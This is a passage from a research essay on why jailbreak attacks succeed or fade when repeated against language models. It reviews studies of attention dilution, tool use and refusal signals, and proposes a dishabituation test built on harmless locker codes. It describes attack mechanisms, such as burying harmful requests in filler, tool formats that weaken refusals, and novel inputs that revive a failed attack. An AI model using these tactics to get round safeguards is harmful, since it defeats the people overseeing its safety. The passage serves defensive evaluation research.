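Context dilution differs from fatigue because the model's total attention doesn't shrink with use. The attention shares add up to 100% at the thousandth fragment, as they did at the first. The request still gets 2% if the user returns after a week, but its share goes back to 67% as soon as someone deletes 990 of the other fragments. Even the comparison between context dilution and sensory adaptation is loose, because nothing in the model has worn down.

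Diluted attention should also make it harder for a model to answer a harmful request, not just to refuse it. Dilution can therefore explain why harmful answers become more common only if refusing a request takes more attention to its harmful parts than answering it does.

This assumption has some support. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared how different parts of a model contribute to an internal signal associated with refusal. Several attention heads raised this signal on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. The layers that process each fragment of text separately raised it about equally on both. Weaker attention to a harmful request could therefore remove the part of the signal that depends on the request's content.

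### What happens when a word repeats

Wang's experiment with repeated words is the closest of these studies to a habituation experiment, because the same stimulus recurs. Wang began each prompt with between 1 and 30 copies of a common noun, then measured how likely the model was to produce that noun next. In the adjacent probe, the model continued straight after the last copy. In the displaced probe, the model completed a new sentence placed after the copies, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

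As the number of copies increased, the noun's probability in the adjacent probe rose and then levelled off. In the displaced probe, it usually rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, with averages ranging from 14% to 73%. For each noun, the decline is the drop from its highest probability at any number of copies to its probability at 30 copies, as a share of the highest. This measure can't be negative, because the highest probability may be the one at 30 copies, so a positive result in every model is weaker evidence than it sounds. Better evidence is that the average curve turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, at least with the sentence quoted above.

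The adjacent probe serves much the same purpose as a specificity test. When a model can still produce a noun right after reading 30 copies of it, neither the length of the prompt nor the repetition has left the model generally unable to read or respond. However, Wang ran the adjacent probe on only three models, and continuing a run of identical words may be much easier than recalling the word in a new sentence.

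Wang also tested which feature of the block of copies mattered by replacing the 30 copies, in four models, with 30 random nouns, 30 copies of "table", 30 words related in meaning, or nothing. The original noun's probability fell to about 3% or less, compared with 4 to 26% after the full block of copies. Wang concludes that the effect depends on exact repetition of the noun, but the low probabilities are unsurprising because none of the replacements contained the noun.

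A smaller experiment in the same paper controls for length more cleanly. The prompt first stated the noun as the answer to a question, then added up to 30 more words, then asked for the answer. When the added words were copies of the noun, three of the four models again showed a decline, though only of 6 to 14%. Random nouns and copies of "table" did not produce the same rise and fall, so prompt length alone doesn't explain it.

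Attention per copy fell as the number of copies grew, mostly because the copies share a fixed total. In the example above, one request among 100 other fragments gets 17% of the attention, while ten copies among the same fragments get 67% together but less than 7% each. Wang found a similar pattern in three of the four models examined. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, as the number of copies rose from three to 30, attention per copy in the last layer fell from 5.4% to 1.6%, attention to the whole block rose from 11% to 47%, and the probability of the noun in the displaced probe roughly halved.

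In that model, the noun became less likely while the copies together received about four times as much attention. This is evidence against a simple dilution account, although Wang measured attention for only ten nouns and did not intervene on it. It also suggests that an attacker who sends template A many times in one conversation may not be diluting attention to A.

### Harmless filler compared with repeated harm

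Harmful text behaves similarly. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail filters on a harmful passage placed inside harmless Wikipedia articles, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The control texts reached the same lengths by repeating the harmful passage.

| What fills the space | Harmful texts detected at the shortest length | At the longest length |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless articles | 76% | 25% |
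| Copies of the harmful passage | 85% | 68% |

Detection fell by 51 percentage points with harmless filler and by 18 with repetition. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking proportion of harmful text, but roughly a third may have come from length itself. At the longest length, four guardrails also gave no usable verdict in 6.5 to 40% of cases.

Chen and colleagues then measured the share of attention on the harmful passage in six of the guardrails. This share fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level with harmless filler, but with repetition it ended above its original level.

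The researchers also changed the model's attention directly, which is much better evidence of cause. They selected the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler, and multiplied the attention those heads gave to the passage by two, four or eight. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads produced no useful improvement, so the gains weren't a side effect of tampering with the model.

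Removing the filler raised detection from 48% to 70%, but boosting attention recovered only a little over a quarter of that difference. Attention in other heads may account for some of the rest. This experiment is still the most direct evidence that lost attention causes a safety failure.

That study concerns filters, though, which only have to detect the harmful passage, while a chat model must also decline to help. Language models in general do seem to get worse at detecting harmful passages in longer texts. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and models became less able to pick out the harmful sentences, though they could still roughly estimate how much of the text was harmful. Neither study measured whether a chat model would have refused.

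### Attention that moves without extra length

Attention can also move away from a request when the context doesn't get longer. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this in four open-weight chat models with seven to nine billion weights each. For each of 100 harmful requests, they compared the attention on the request with and without attack text around it. They call the ratio the attention rate, so a rate of 0.5 means the attack text halved the attention on the request.

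In one set of tests, the attack text stayed at 60 tokens while its wording became more effective. For the model Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Because the length was constant, the fall must have come from what the text said, which changed the scores in the formula rather than the number of fragments. Two other families of attack showed the same pattern, with the request receiving less attention as the attack text became more effective.

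This is only a correlation. The attack text may have worked by drawing attention away from the request, or it may have worked in some other way and drawn attention as a side effect. Hu and colleagues went further by testing a defence called attention sharpening, which widens the gaps between scores by dividing each one by a number T below 1 before the formula turns them into shares. With T = 0.5, the request in the earlier example scores 6 instead of 3, and its share among 100 other fragments rises from 17% to 80%.

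Hu and colleagues tested the defence on attack prompts that had already succeeded. It cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to an average of 51%, with a low of 28% in Gemma2-9B and a high of 75% in Mistral-7B. Performance on harmless instructions fell only slightly. A judge preferred the defended models' answers to an older model's 80.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% without the defence.

The starting figure of 100% partly reflects how the researchers chose the prompts. The models' replies vary between attempts, so some prompts that worked once would have failed on a second try even without a defence. When attackers adapted their prompts to the defence, the average success rate was 42% without sharpening and 23% with the strongest version. This difference is smaller but more convincing.

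Sharpening may also work for the wrong reason, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. It increases attention to whatever already scores highest, which may be the attack text. If one fragment of attack text scores 4 in the earlier example with 100 other fragments, setting T = 0.5 leaves the request's share at about 12% but raises the attack fragment's share from 31% to 86%. The attack may then fail because the model gives the request too little attention and writes something irrelevant. Counting refusals and irrelevant replies separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

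Attention to the harmful words may be the wrong quantity to measure. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified attention heads that support refusal in models that can reason before they answer, and intervening on the heads confirmed this role. When the models skipped the reasoning, these heads attended to the empty space reserved for it, not to the request. A study that tracked only attention to the request would have missed their contribution.

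### Tool calls and a reinserted request

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) offer context dilution as one explanation for a failure in much larger models. They tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on harmful requests that combined a picture with a question. Each model answered once without tools and once with access to four tools, which could zoom in on the picture, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it.

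Every model refused less often with tools, on all three sets of requests. The average rate of failing to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls.

Dilution would produce that pattern, since every tool call adds material to the context. But the models chose how many calls to make, so the number of calls could be a result of the decision to help rather than its cause. A model that is going to refuse has little reason to zoom in on the picture first, while one that is going to help may need to see it in more detail. Assigning the number of calls at random would distinguish between these explanations.

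One of Takehi and colleagues' controls does hold the tool fixed. They compared a working zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture unchanged. The average failure rate was 34.0% with the working tool and 34.2% with the fake one, so models did not fail because zooming had cropped out the harmful part of the picture. This result fits dilution, which needs only that something be added, but it fits equally well with the idea that using a tool makes a model more compliant, whatever the tool returns.

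In another experiment, when a model that had used at least one tool gave its final answer, the researchers discarded the answer, showed the model the original picture and question again, turned the tools off and asked for a new answer. The new message didn't hint that the request might be harmful, but all the models refused more often.

Takehi and colleagues report that the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average, but they don't say whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. A drop of 7.6 points would take the average from 38.0% to 30.4%, below the models' 32.3% failure rate without tools. A relative reduction would take it to about 35.1%, meaning that reinsertion undid about half of the harm from tool use. The relative reading is much more likely, because the researchers describe reinsertion as a partial remedy.

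This looks like dishabituation, because the original stimulus comes back after different material and a lost response partly returns. But the parts play different roles:

| | Dishabituation test | Reinsertion |
|---|---|---|
| What weakens the response | Repetition of A | Other material that follows A |
| What is meant to restore it | A different stimulus, B | A itself |
| What a recovery suggests | The system could detect A all along | The system had partly lost track of A |

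Reinsertion directly repairs the proposed problem, much as turning up the volume would help someone with dulled hearing and a flash of light would not. If reinsertion works, that counts in favour of lost detection.

It is fairly weak evidence even for that. The models also got a second attempt, an extra message and a context in which they could no longer use tools, and any of these might have made them more cautious. Takehi and colleagues did not include a comparison group that got a neutral extra message. Such a group would serve the same purpose as the fruit flies that rested without being shaken.

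### Registering harm without refusing

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition and refusal inside the model. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average the states that harmful requests produce and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, and they can score any new state by how far it lies along it. They usually measure how well such a score works with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

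If models failed because they stopped detecting the harm, this score should get worse as an attack continues. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) instead found that harmful and harmless conversations generally became easier to tell apart in later turns, in three open-weight models. They were also easier to tell apart when the model had the whole conversation than when it had only the latest message. The direction for harmfulness was only weakly related to a second direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

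Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm. That conclusion is reasonable, but the measurement shows only that researchers can read the information, not that the model uses it. Later messages may also be more explicit. The second direction is a stand-in for refusal, since an attack can fail without the model refusing.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested dilution against a specific rival. They gave Llama 3.1-8B the same harmful requests as an ordinary chatbot and as an agent with tools, and its refusal rate fell from 58% to 3%. An agent's input is longer, so dilution could be responsible. It also includes tool specifications, which are descriptions of each tool in a rigid, code-like format. To separate the two, the researchers padded the chatbot's input with harmless text until it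 was about as long as the agent's, then measured how well a refusal direction from the ordinary chatbot separated harmful from harmless requests:

| Model | Chatbot | Chatbot with padding | Agent with tool specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.815 |

Padding accounts for about 6% of the fall in Llama, 16% in Mistral and 30% in Qwen, so length matters much less than the tool specifications. Rewriting the specifications as plain text raised Llama's score from 0.740 to 0.885. Keeping their format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Pan and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate the format with taking action.

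The same explanation might apply to the models in Takehi and colleagues' study. The researchers also turned the tools off when they reinserted the request, so the improvement may have come partly from a weaker cue to act.

Refusals can fail even in a short context. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. While such a model read a harmful request, its refusal signal partly aligned with that of a related model without this kind of reasoning, but the signal dropped sharply at the first token the model wrote. That token was usually something agreeable, such as "Okay", even when the model went on to refuse. Making the model begin with "Safety" instead cut attack success from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. Adding the refusal direction to the model's internal state at that point had a similar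 effect. The models had evidently taken in enough of the request to refuse it.

Interventions like these are stronger evidence than attention measurements, but their success doesn't identify the original cause. Adding a refusal signal can make a model refuse more, whatever had weakened its refusals. Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence than a successful intervention alone, because they intervened exactly where they had seen the signal drop.

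Pan and colleagues came closer to testing a cause. They measured how the tool format changed the model's internal state on harmful requests, then subtracted that particular change while the model was replying. Since the input stayed the same, any effect had to come from the change they had reversed. They tried three strengths on Llama 3.1-8B:

| Strength of the correction | Refused | Made the harmful tool call | Produced invalid output |
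|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The moderate correction restored many refusals, which is good evidence that the tool format had helped suppress them. The strongest correction stopped every harmful tool call, but only because the model could no longer produce a usable reply. Counting only successful attacks would therefore make this broken model look like the safest of the four.

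## How would a dishabituation test on a language model work?

Attacks also fail against a broken model, so a dishabituation test needs several different measurements, all starting from the same point. No known published study has run such a test on a language model, so the following design is a proposal, though researchers have used most of its parts separately.

### A harmless secret

The test can use harmless secrets. Testers can give the model 40 made-up locker codes, each a pair of ordinary words such as "copper lantern", and tell it that 30 are private and 10 are public. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the private code it was asked for. A computer can score most replies by searching for that code. The search should include simple disguises, such as the code spelled backwards or translated into French.

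With 30 private codes, each use of template A can ask for a different one. If there were only one code, a model that revealed it at the first attempt could reveal it again by copying its own reply, which would still be in the conversation.

Results from the locker stand-in may not apply to weapons, because the rule about lockers is in the context, where later text can dilute it, while a model's reluctance to help build a weapon comes mostly from training. Jordan found that the type of request can reverse an effect. After refusing a more extreme version of a request, Claude Opus 5 was more likely to give an opinion about an institution, but 13.3 percentage points less likely to comply with requests from public safety tests. Testers could check whether the locker result carries over by repeating the experiment with something mild that models are trained to decline, such as a cruel poem about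 a classmate.

### Repeating the attack and copying the conversation

The tester uses A 20 times in one conversation, asking for a different private code each time. Between attempts, the model does a short office task, such as rewording an email. The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance rather than stop after a run of failures, because such a run can be luck, as some were in the fruit fly experiment.

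The tester then saves the conversation and continues identical copies of it in different ways. *MedFork* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for testing how a model playing a doctor handles faulty medical evidence. The protocol saves the dialogue and the state of a simulated patient, then runs several continuations from that point with the same settings. Consultations started separately can diverge before the faulty evidence appears, so that evidence might not be the cause of a different final diagnosis. So far the team has only worked through an example by hand.

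*DailySafe* (2026) made similar comparisons on current models. It used two versions of each of 60 conversations, changing one earlier message and keeping the final request and the model's previous replies the same. In one case, a garage had 2.10 metres of clearance and the user's vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the danger was present and 85.0% when the edit had removed it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. The edited message must have caused these differences, because nothing else in the conversations differed. An unrelated interruption would probably have a smaller effect, since the edited facts bore directly on the final request.

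A tester can copy a conversation and disturb only one copy, a comparison that animal researchers can only approximate. The fly researchers couldn't shake a fly and also leave it undisturbed, so they had to compare separate groups of flies. Using a new copy for each test also keeps the tests from interfering with one another. For example, a question that reminds the model of its rules would spoil any later test in the same conversation, but it has no effect on the other copies.

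The copies need care in a few respects:

- The model itself may change. Eight of Jordan's nine models had no fixed version, so anyone repeating the experiment would be testing whatever the companies were running at the time. The tester should run all the continuations over the same few days, in random order.
- An agent's situation includes more than text. The template for this kind of test in *BLINDSPOT* (2026) preserves the messages, the agent's replies, the outputs of its tools and the state of its environment. If the agent deleted a file before the copying point, the file has to be missing from every copy.
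- The tester should generate the unchanged continuation afresh. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers picked out chatbot messages that had scored at least 7 for concern, then generated new replies to both the original conversation and a calmer version. Messages chosen for their high scores would often score lower on a second attempt anyway. Comparing two new replies kept that drop from looking like an effect of the calmer version.

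### Eight branches

The test has eight branches. Seven continue a copy of the saved conversation, and one starts a new conversation.

| Branch | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A again | How often A works without an interruption |
| A novel input, then A | Whether something different makes A work again |
| Filler of the same length, then A | Whether extra text alone makes A work again |
| A′, a near variant of A | Whether the resistance extends beyond the exact wording |
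| B, a different template | Whether the model still reveals private codes to other attacks |
| Requests for public codes, and other ordinary tasks | Whether the model still works properly |
| A question about whether a code is private | Whether the model still recognises the request as forbidden |
| A in a new conversation, with the same list of codes | Whether the change depends on the saved conversation |

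Asking for public codes is a good test of the model's abilities because reciting a public code takes almost the same output as reciting a private one. If the model correctly recites the public code for locker 35, it is very unlikely to have lost the ability to recite the private code for locker 12. This test serves the same purpose as checking that a dog's leg muscles still work during scratching.

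The question about privacy should cover equal numbers of public and private lockers. If it covered only private ones, a model that called every code private would always be right. The question also draws attention to the rule, so a correct answer shows only that the model can recognise the request when asked. The model may not have used that information when it replied to A.

The tester also needs to know how well A′ and B work in conversations without repeated attacks. If B obtains a code 30% of the time after 20 uses of A, the resistance may have spread to B, or B may always have been a weak attack.

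If A has stopped working, further copies of the conversation can help show which part of it is responsible. The conversation contains the model's refusals as well as the attacks, and the model may be continuing its own run of refusals. The tester can keep the attacks and replace each refusal with a neutral reply, such as a notice that the message could not be delivered. If A starts working again, the resistance depended on the earlier refusals and not on the attacks alone.

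### Choosing the novel input and the filler

Unlike the massage, which repaired the tired neck, the novel input must not repair any fault the test is meant to detect. For example, it shouldn't mention lockers, codes or rules, because a reminder could restore lost recognition. A chess puzzle would probably work. The filler could be another office task, which wouldn't be novel because the model has already done 19 of them in that conversation.

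The chess puzzle and the filler should match in length and number of turns. Some products delete or summarise the oldest turns when a conversation gets too long, so a long puzzle could push the record of earlier attacks out of the context, and A might work again for that reason alone. Filler of equal length would push out about as much, so if the lost record were the cause, A should work again after the filler too.

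The kind of text also matters. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded harmful tasks for GPT-4.1-nano, the model scored highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related encyclopedia text, random tokens and, last, descriptions of other tasks. Random tokens would therefore be a poor match for a chess puzzle, even at the same length.

In *Interrupting the Loop*, a change of subject altered what base models wrote next, while a paragraph break alone made no detectable difference. The study was about storytelling, but it suggests that an interruption needs some content. It also gives a reason to use each novel input only once per conversation, since the model often copied out its earlier passages when the experimenter rotated the same four interruptions. Dishabituators also lose effect with repetition in animals, according to the list of habituation characteristics that Rankin and colleagues revised.

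Waiting can't replace filler, because a saved conversation doesn't change overnight. A should work as often next week as it does today unless something outside the conversation has changed. Smart and colleagues distinguish devices that recover when left alone from those that need a counter-stimulus, such as the nickel oxide film that needed ozone. Resistance stored in a conversation would be more like the film. The closest thing to rest is a few more uneventful turns, which the filler provides.

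### Measuring the effect

In this invented example, the tester creates 200 conversations and continues each one once in every branch. A obtains the code in 60% of the conversations on its first use, but in only 15% by the twentieth. In the copies, A works 40% of the time after the novel input and 16% after filler, a difference of 24 percentage points. Filler makes almost no difference, so extra text can't explain the recovery.

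Some of that difference could be chance. With n runs in each branch and success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 200] ≈ 0.043

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.5 points, in each direction, so the true difference is probably between 15.5 and 32.5 points. This calculation treats the two branches as separate samples, but they come from the same 200 conversations, so a paired analysis would usually give a slightly narrower interval.

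The 24 points may include some sensitization, meaning that a chess puzzle might make the model more forthcoming whether or not it has met A before. To measure this, the tester creates another 200 conversations in which harmless requests replace the 20 attacks. The tester then adds the same novel inputs and filler, followed by A for the first time.

Jordan's results suggest that this step is worth taking, since one harmless question on the same topic made the models 17.8 percentage points less likely, on average, to give an opinion. Jordan notes that the experiment lacked a control condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic. In a dishabituation test, giving the novel input in a conversation without repeated attacks would provide the equivalent control.

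Suppose the extra conversations give these results:

| Earlier conversation | A works after the novel input | A works after filler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A used 20 times | 40% | 16% | 24 points |
| Harmless requests only | 64% | 58% | 6 points |

Let R stand for the success rate of A after repeated attacks and U for its success rate without them. The dishabituation effect, D, is the difference between the two differences:

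D = (R after novel input − R after filler) − (U after novel input − U after filler)

D = 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points

D is more uncertain because it combines four estimates. The standard error of the 6-point difference is about 0.049, so the standard error of D is √(0.043² + 0.049²) ≈ 0.065. The 95% interval for D is about ±13 points, or 5 to 31. This is fairly good evidence that the novel input did more than make the model generally forthcoming, but the effect could be small or large. The tester would need about 450 conversations of each type to narrow the interval back to ±8.5 points.

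The filler column of the table shows that A works 58% of the time after a conversation of harmless requests. It works only 16% of the time after a similarly long conversation full of attacks, so length alone can't explain the gap.

The subtraction assumes that sensitization would add the same 6 points whether A started at 58% or at 16%. It may instead multiply the odds of success. Going from 58% to 64% multiplies the odds by about 1.29. The same increase in odds would raise 16% only to about 20%, so sensitization would explain 4 of the 24 points instead of 6. The choice between points and odds matters little here, but it would matter more if A worked 95% of the time at first, because sensitization could then hardly raise its success rate further. Testers should pick a template with a moderate success rate and decide how to measure the effect before they see the results.

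The tester should also add new conversations before running extra copies of old ones. Jordan found that most of the variation in effects came from real differences between requests, so asking the same question more often added little precision. Suppose the tester had created only 20 conversations and continued each ten times per branch, which still makes 200 runs per branch. If the true effect varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval around the 24-point difference would widen from ±8.5 to about ±12.

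### Which pattern points to which cause

A drop in attack success could have at least five causes, and they predict different results across the branches:

| Cause | Novel input compared with filler | Template B | Public codes | Question about privacy | A in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned resistance | A works more often if the novel input disrupts the learning | Often still works | Correct | Correct | Works again |
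| Lost recognition | No difference | Fails if the loss is general | Some errors | Wrong | Works again |
| Output breakdown | No difference | Fails | Muddled | Muddled | Works again |
| Blanket refusal | Usually no difference, unless the change of subject ends the run of refusals | Refused | Refused | Refused, or "private" for every code | Works again |
| External filter | Usually no difference | Depends on what the filter blocks | Correct, unless the filter blocks the whole conversation | Correct, with the same exception | Usually still fails |

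The table assumes that any learning is stored in the conversation. If it is stored elsewhere, A may fail in a new conversation too.

The model may have learned to resist A so well that a novel input, such as a chess puzzle, has no more effect than filler. The other branches can still support learned resistance in that case. If A fails, B works, the model gives public codes correctly and A works in a new conversation, then output breakdown and blanket refusal are both poor explanations. If A works again after the novel input, that helps identify the cause but also means that the protection has lapsed.

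Learned resistance and a filter that recognises A can look almost the same. The new conversation helps tell them apart, but a filter that reads the whole conversation might also let A through there. It is best to record filter blocks separately, as Jordan did. Hadeliya and colleagues sent most of their requests through an outside service, and could not fully separate the effects of its filters from the models' own behaviour.

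If refusals are falling, the tester uses refusal rates in the formula for D, which then measures how far the refusals return. The same five causes make different predictions, and there is also a sixth possibility, that the refusal itself has habituated:

| Cause | What should accompany the falling refusals |
|---|---|
| Learned resistance | The model reveals fewer private codes too, because it now redirects these requests instead of refusing them |
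| Lost recognition | The model reveals more private codes and wrongly says that they are public |
| Output breakdown | The replies are muddled, and requests for public codes fail |
| Blanket refusal | This can't be the cause, since refusals would rise |
| External filter | The filter blocks A before the model can refuse it, so blocks rise as refusals fall |
| Habituated refusal | The model reveals more private codes but still recognises them as private, and refusals return more after the novel input than after filler |

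Safe replies became rarer in the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis tested. The models may have stopped recognizing the request as harmful, or they may have still recognized it but become habituated and refused less. Asking the models, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the original request was acceptable would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Changes stored outside the conversation

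Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next. To test one of these, the tester uses A once in each of 20 separate conversations, lets the product update its notes after each, and then copies the notes. Every branch begins in a new conversation with its own copy of the notes. The novel input and the filler each take up a whole conversation. The product then updates its notes again, and the tester uses A in another new conversation.

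The tester can also move the notes to an account where A has never been tried. If A fails there too, the notes are enough to produce the resistance. If space for notes is limited, notes about a chess puzzle may replace notes about A and cause a false result. The tester should therefore compare the notes from before and after the puzzle, and check that the filler conversation displaced about as many notes as the puzzle did.

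If the change is in the model's weights, repetition means further training on recorded attacks, and the saved copy is a version of the weights. The developer trains one copy on unfamiliar material and another on the same amount of familiar material, then tries A on both. Every trial now takes place in a new conversation, so the new-conversation branch is no longer a useful comparison. Instead, the developer tries A on the version of the model from before the training on attacks.

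Further training on any material can overwrite what a model has learned, so attack A might work again because the training had erased the resistance. The copy trained on familiar material shows how much of this to expect. Two hundred replies from one retrained copy show how that copy behaves, but not how much a second training run would differ. The developer would therefore need several training runs for each branch, which could be expensive, and would need access to the model's weights.

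Outside testers also can't copy a company's filters or its records about an account. They could instead split new accounts at random into two groups, sending A repeatedly from one and only harmless requests from the other. This design again requires separate groups, as in the animal experiments, and enough accounts to even out chance differences.

### Do animal methods fit language models?

A sceptic might object that this design borrows from research on animals, which have senses and muscles that a language model lacks. Philosophers have raised similar worries about comparing natural and artificial intelligence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes such comparisons as more varied and ambitious than ever, but also more "fraught".

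Researchers who compare the minds of different species can fairly reply that their methods were made for unfamiliar subjects. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue that tests designed for people can make researchers miss abilities a system has or credit it with abilities it lacks. Animal psychologists have made both mistakes and developed ways to avoid them.

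The way a language model splits text into tokens could distort the results of the locker test. Much of language models' trouble with sums involving large numbers comes from how they split the numbers, which is one reason to use pairs of ordinary words as codes instead of long strings of digits. A variant that looks almost identical to A may also split into quite different tokens. Voudouris and colleagues compare the trouble with sums to early experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward when someone moved it inside a container. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward.

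The opposite mistake is to credit a subject with an ability it lacks. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading small changes of expression. A model that refuses everything could likewise seem to have learned to resist A. Asking it for a public code would expose the mistake, because it would refuse that too.

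The controls can have unnoticed flaws. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it back down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. Other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they varied which scenes included the bounce, the infants preferred the puppet from those scenes. The first study's lead author disputed this result, but a replication in 37 laboratories later found no significant preference for the helper.

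A chess puzzle might make A work more often for reasons other than the puzzle's novelty. For example, it might be friendlier in tone than the office tasks or draw a longer reply from the model. Using several kinds of novel input would help, because they are less likely to all share the same accidental feature.

Researchers already use animal-learning methods on language models. In *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a model repeatedly sees a harmless cue followed by a bad outcome, such as a tool timing out after a particular phrase. The researchers then check whether the model avoids the cue. Each task in *CheeseBench* (2026) corresponds to a published rodent experiment, and the model's only feedback is a numerical reward. These studies show that such experiments are practical, but not that the results mean the same thing in a model as in a rat.

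The sceptic is partly right on that point. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that a system can reach human-like judgements through internal processes quite unlike a person's. If A worked again after a chess puzzle, this would not show that the model habituates the way a fly does. But the design requires only a repeatable input, a measurable response, and rival explanations that predict different results, not a shared mechanism.

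Testers can also check whether the method works on models, which is much harder to do with animals. They can produce each cause on purpose and see whether the branches identify it:

- For learned resistance, they add a note to the conversation that describes template A and warns the model against it.
- For lost recognition, they bury the rule about lockers under harmless text until the model can no longer tell which codes are private.
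- For output breakdown, they raise the randomness of the model's word choices until its replies become muddled.
- For blanket refusal, they instruct the model to decline everything.
- For an external filter, they place a simple program in front of the model that blocks any message resembling A.

Someone who doesn't know the cause in each case should then try to identify it from the results alone. If they often confuse output breakdown with learned resistance, the testers would have to change the branches before trusting them on a model whose resistance has an unknown cause.

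## Does a learned decline amount to robustness?

A model can learn to resist one attack and remain vulnerable to another. Similarly, an office worker who has learned not to click on a particular scam email may still click when the same scam arrives under another company's name. A safety team needs to know how far the resistance extends. Some of the best evidence that resistance was learned is also evidence that it is narrow or easy to undo.

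### When good evidence is bad news

In the locker test, it would be evidence of learned resistance if template B, which is unrelated to A, still obtained private codes after A had stopped working. This would show that the model hasn't simply broken down, but it would also mean that an attacker could switch from A to B. Very narrow resistance may even fail against A′, which is A with a few words changed.

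The other is dishabituation. In the invented example, A obtained the code 16% of the time after routine filler and 40% of the time after a chess puzzle. This is evidence against fatigue, because a puzzle can't repair a worn-out system. It also means an attacker can more than double the chance of success by pasting in a chess puzzle.

Testers can avoid the first conflict because requests for public codes already show whether the model still works, so a second attack doesn't need to succeed. If the model resists A, A′ and B but still recites public codes, it has neither broken down nor started refusing everything.

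The second conflict, which is harder to avoid, is that a robust defence should fail the dishabituation test, since attack A should work no more often after the puzzle than after the filler. Researchers then need other evidence that the model learned its resistance, such as the effect of removing the notes or earlier turns that might store it.

### The generalisation curve

In Sherrington's work on dogs, the effect of repeated stimulation spread to nearby spots on the skin and faded with distance, which suggests a more informative measure than pass or fail.

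A generalisation curve shows the same thing for an attack. It plots attack success against distance from the repeated template, with A at zero, A′ close by and B far away. Testers should measure every attack before and after the model's exposure to A, because a distant attack may always have been weak. If S₀(d) is the success rate at distance d before the exposure and S₁(d) is the rate afterwards, the protection gained is:

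G(d) = S₀(d) − S₁(d)

A second curve shows how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble the attacks. In the locker test, for example, a tester could put a request for a public code inside template A.

The invented results below compare three models that have each met A many times. All three started with the success rates in the second column.

| What the tester sends | Before | Memorised template | Learned attack family | Blanket refusal |
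|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% succeed | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| A′, a light rewording | 60% succeed | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| Another template from A's family | 50% succeed | 48% | 15% | 1% |
| B, from an unrelated family | 40% succeed | 40% | 38% | 1% |
| Benign look-alikes | 3% refused | 4% | 6% | 95% |

The first two models would look equally safe in a test that used only A. But suppose an attacker tries A, then A′, then the other template from the same family, and the three outcomes are independent. Before the exposure, the chance that at least one works was 92%. Afterwards, it is still 70% for the model that memorised the template, compared with 26% for the one that learned the family.

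Blanket refusal looks best in every row except the last, so a safety team that didn't test benign look-alikes might choose the model that has stopped being useful.

### How far is one attack from another?

Sherrington could measure distance in centimetres, but the distance between two prompts has no standard unit. The simplest approach is to compare their text. Researchers studying Tensor Trust, for instance, grouped attacks by how many five-character strings they shared. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but a translation of A might share almost no strings with A even though it uses the same trick.

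Another approach compares the internal states that prompts produce in a model. The defence that Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, describe uses cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

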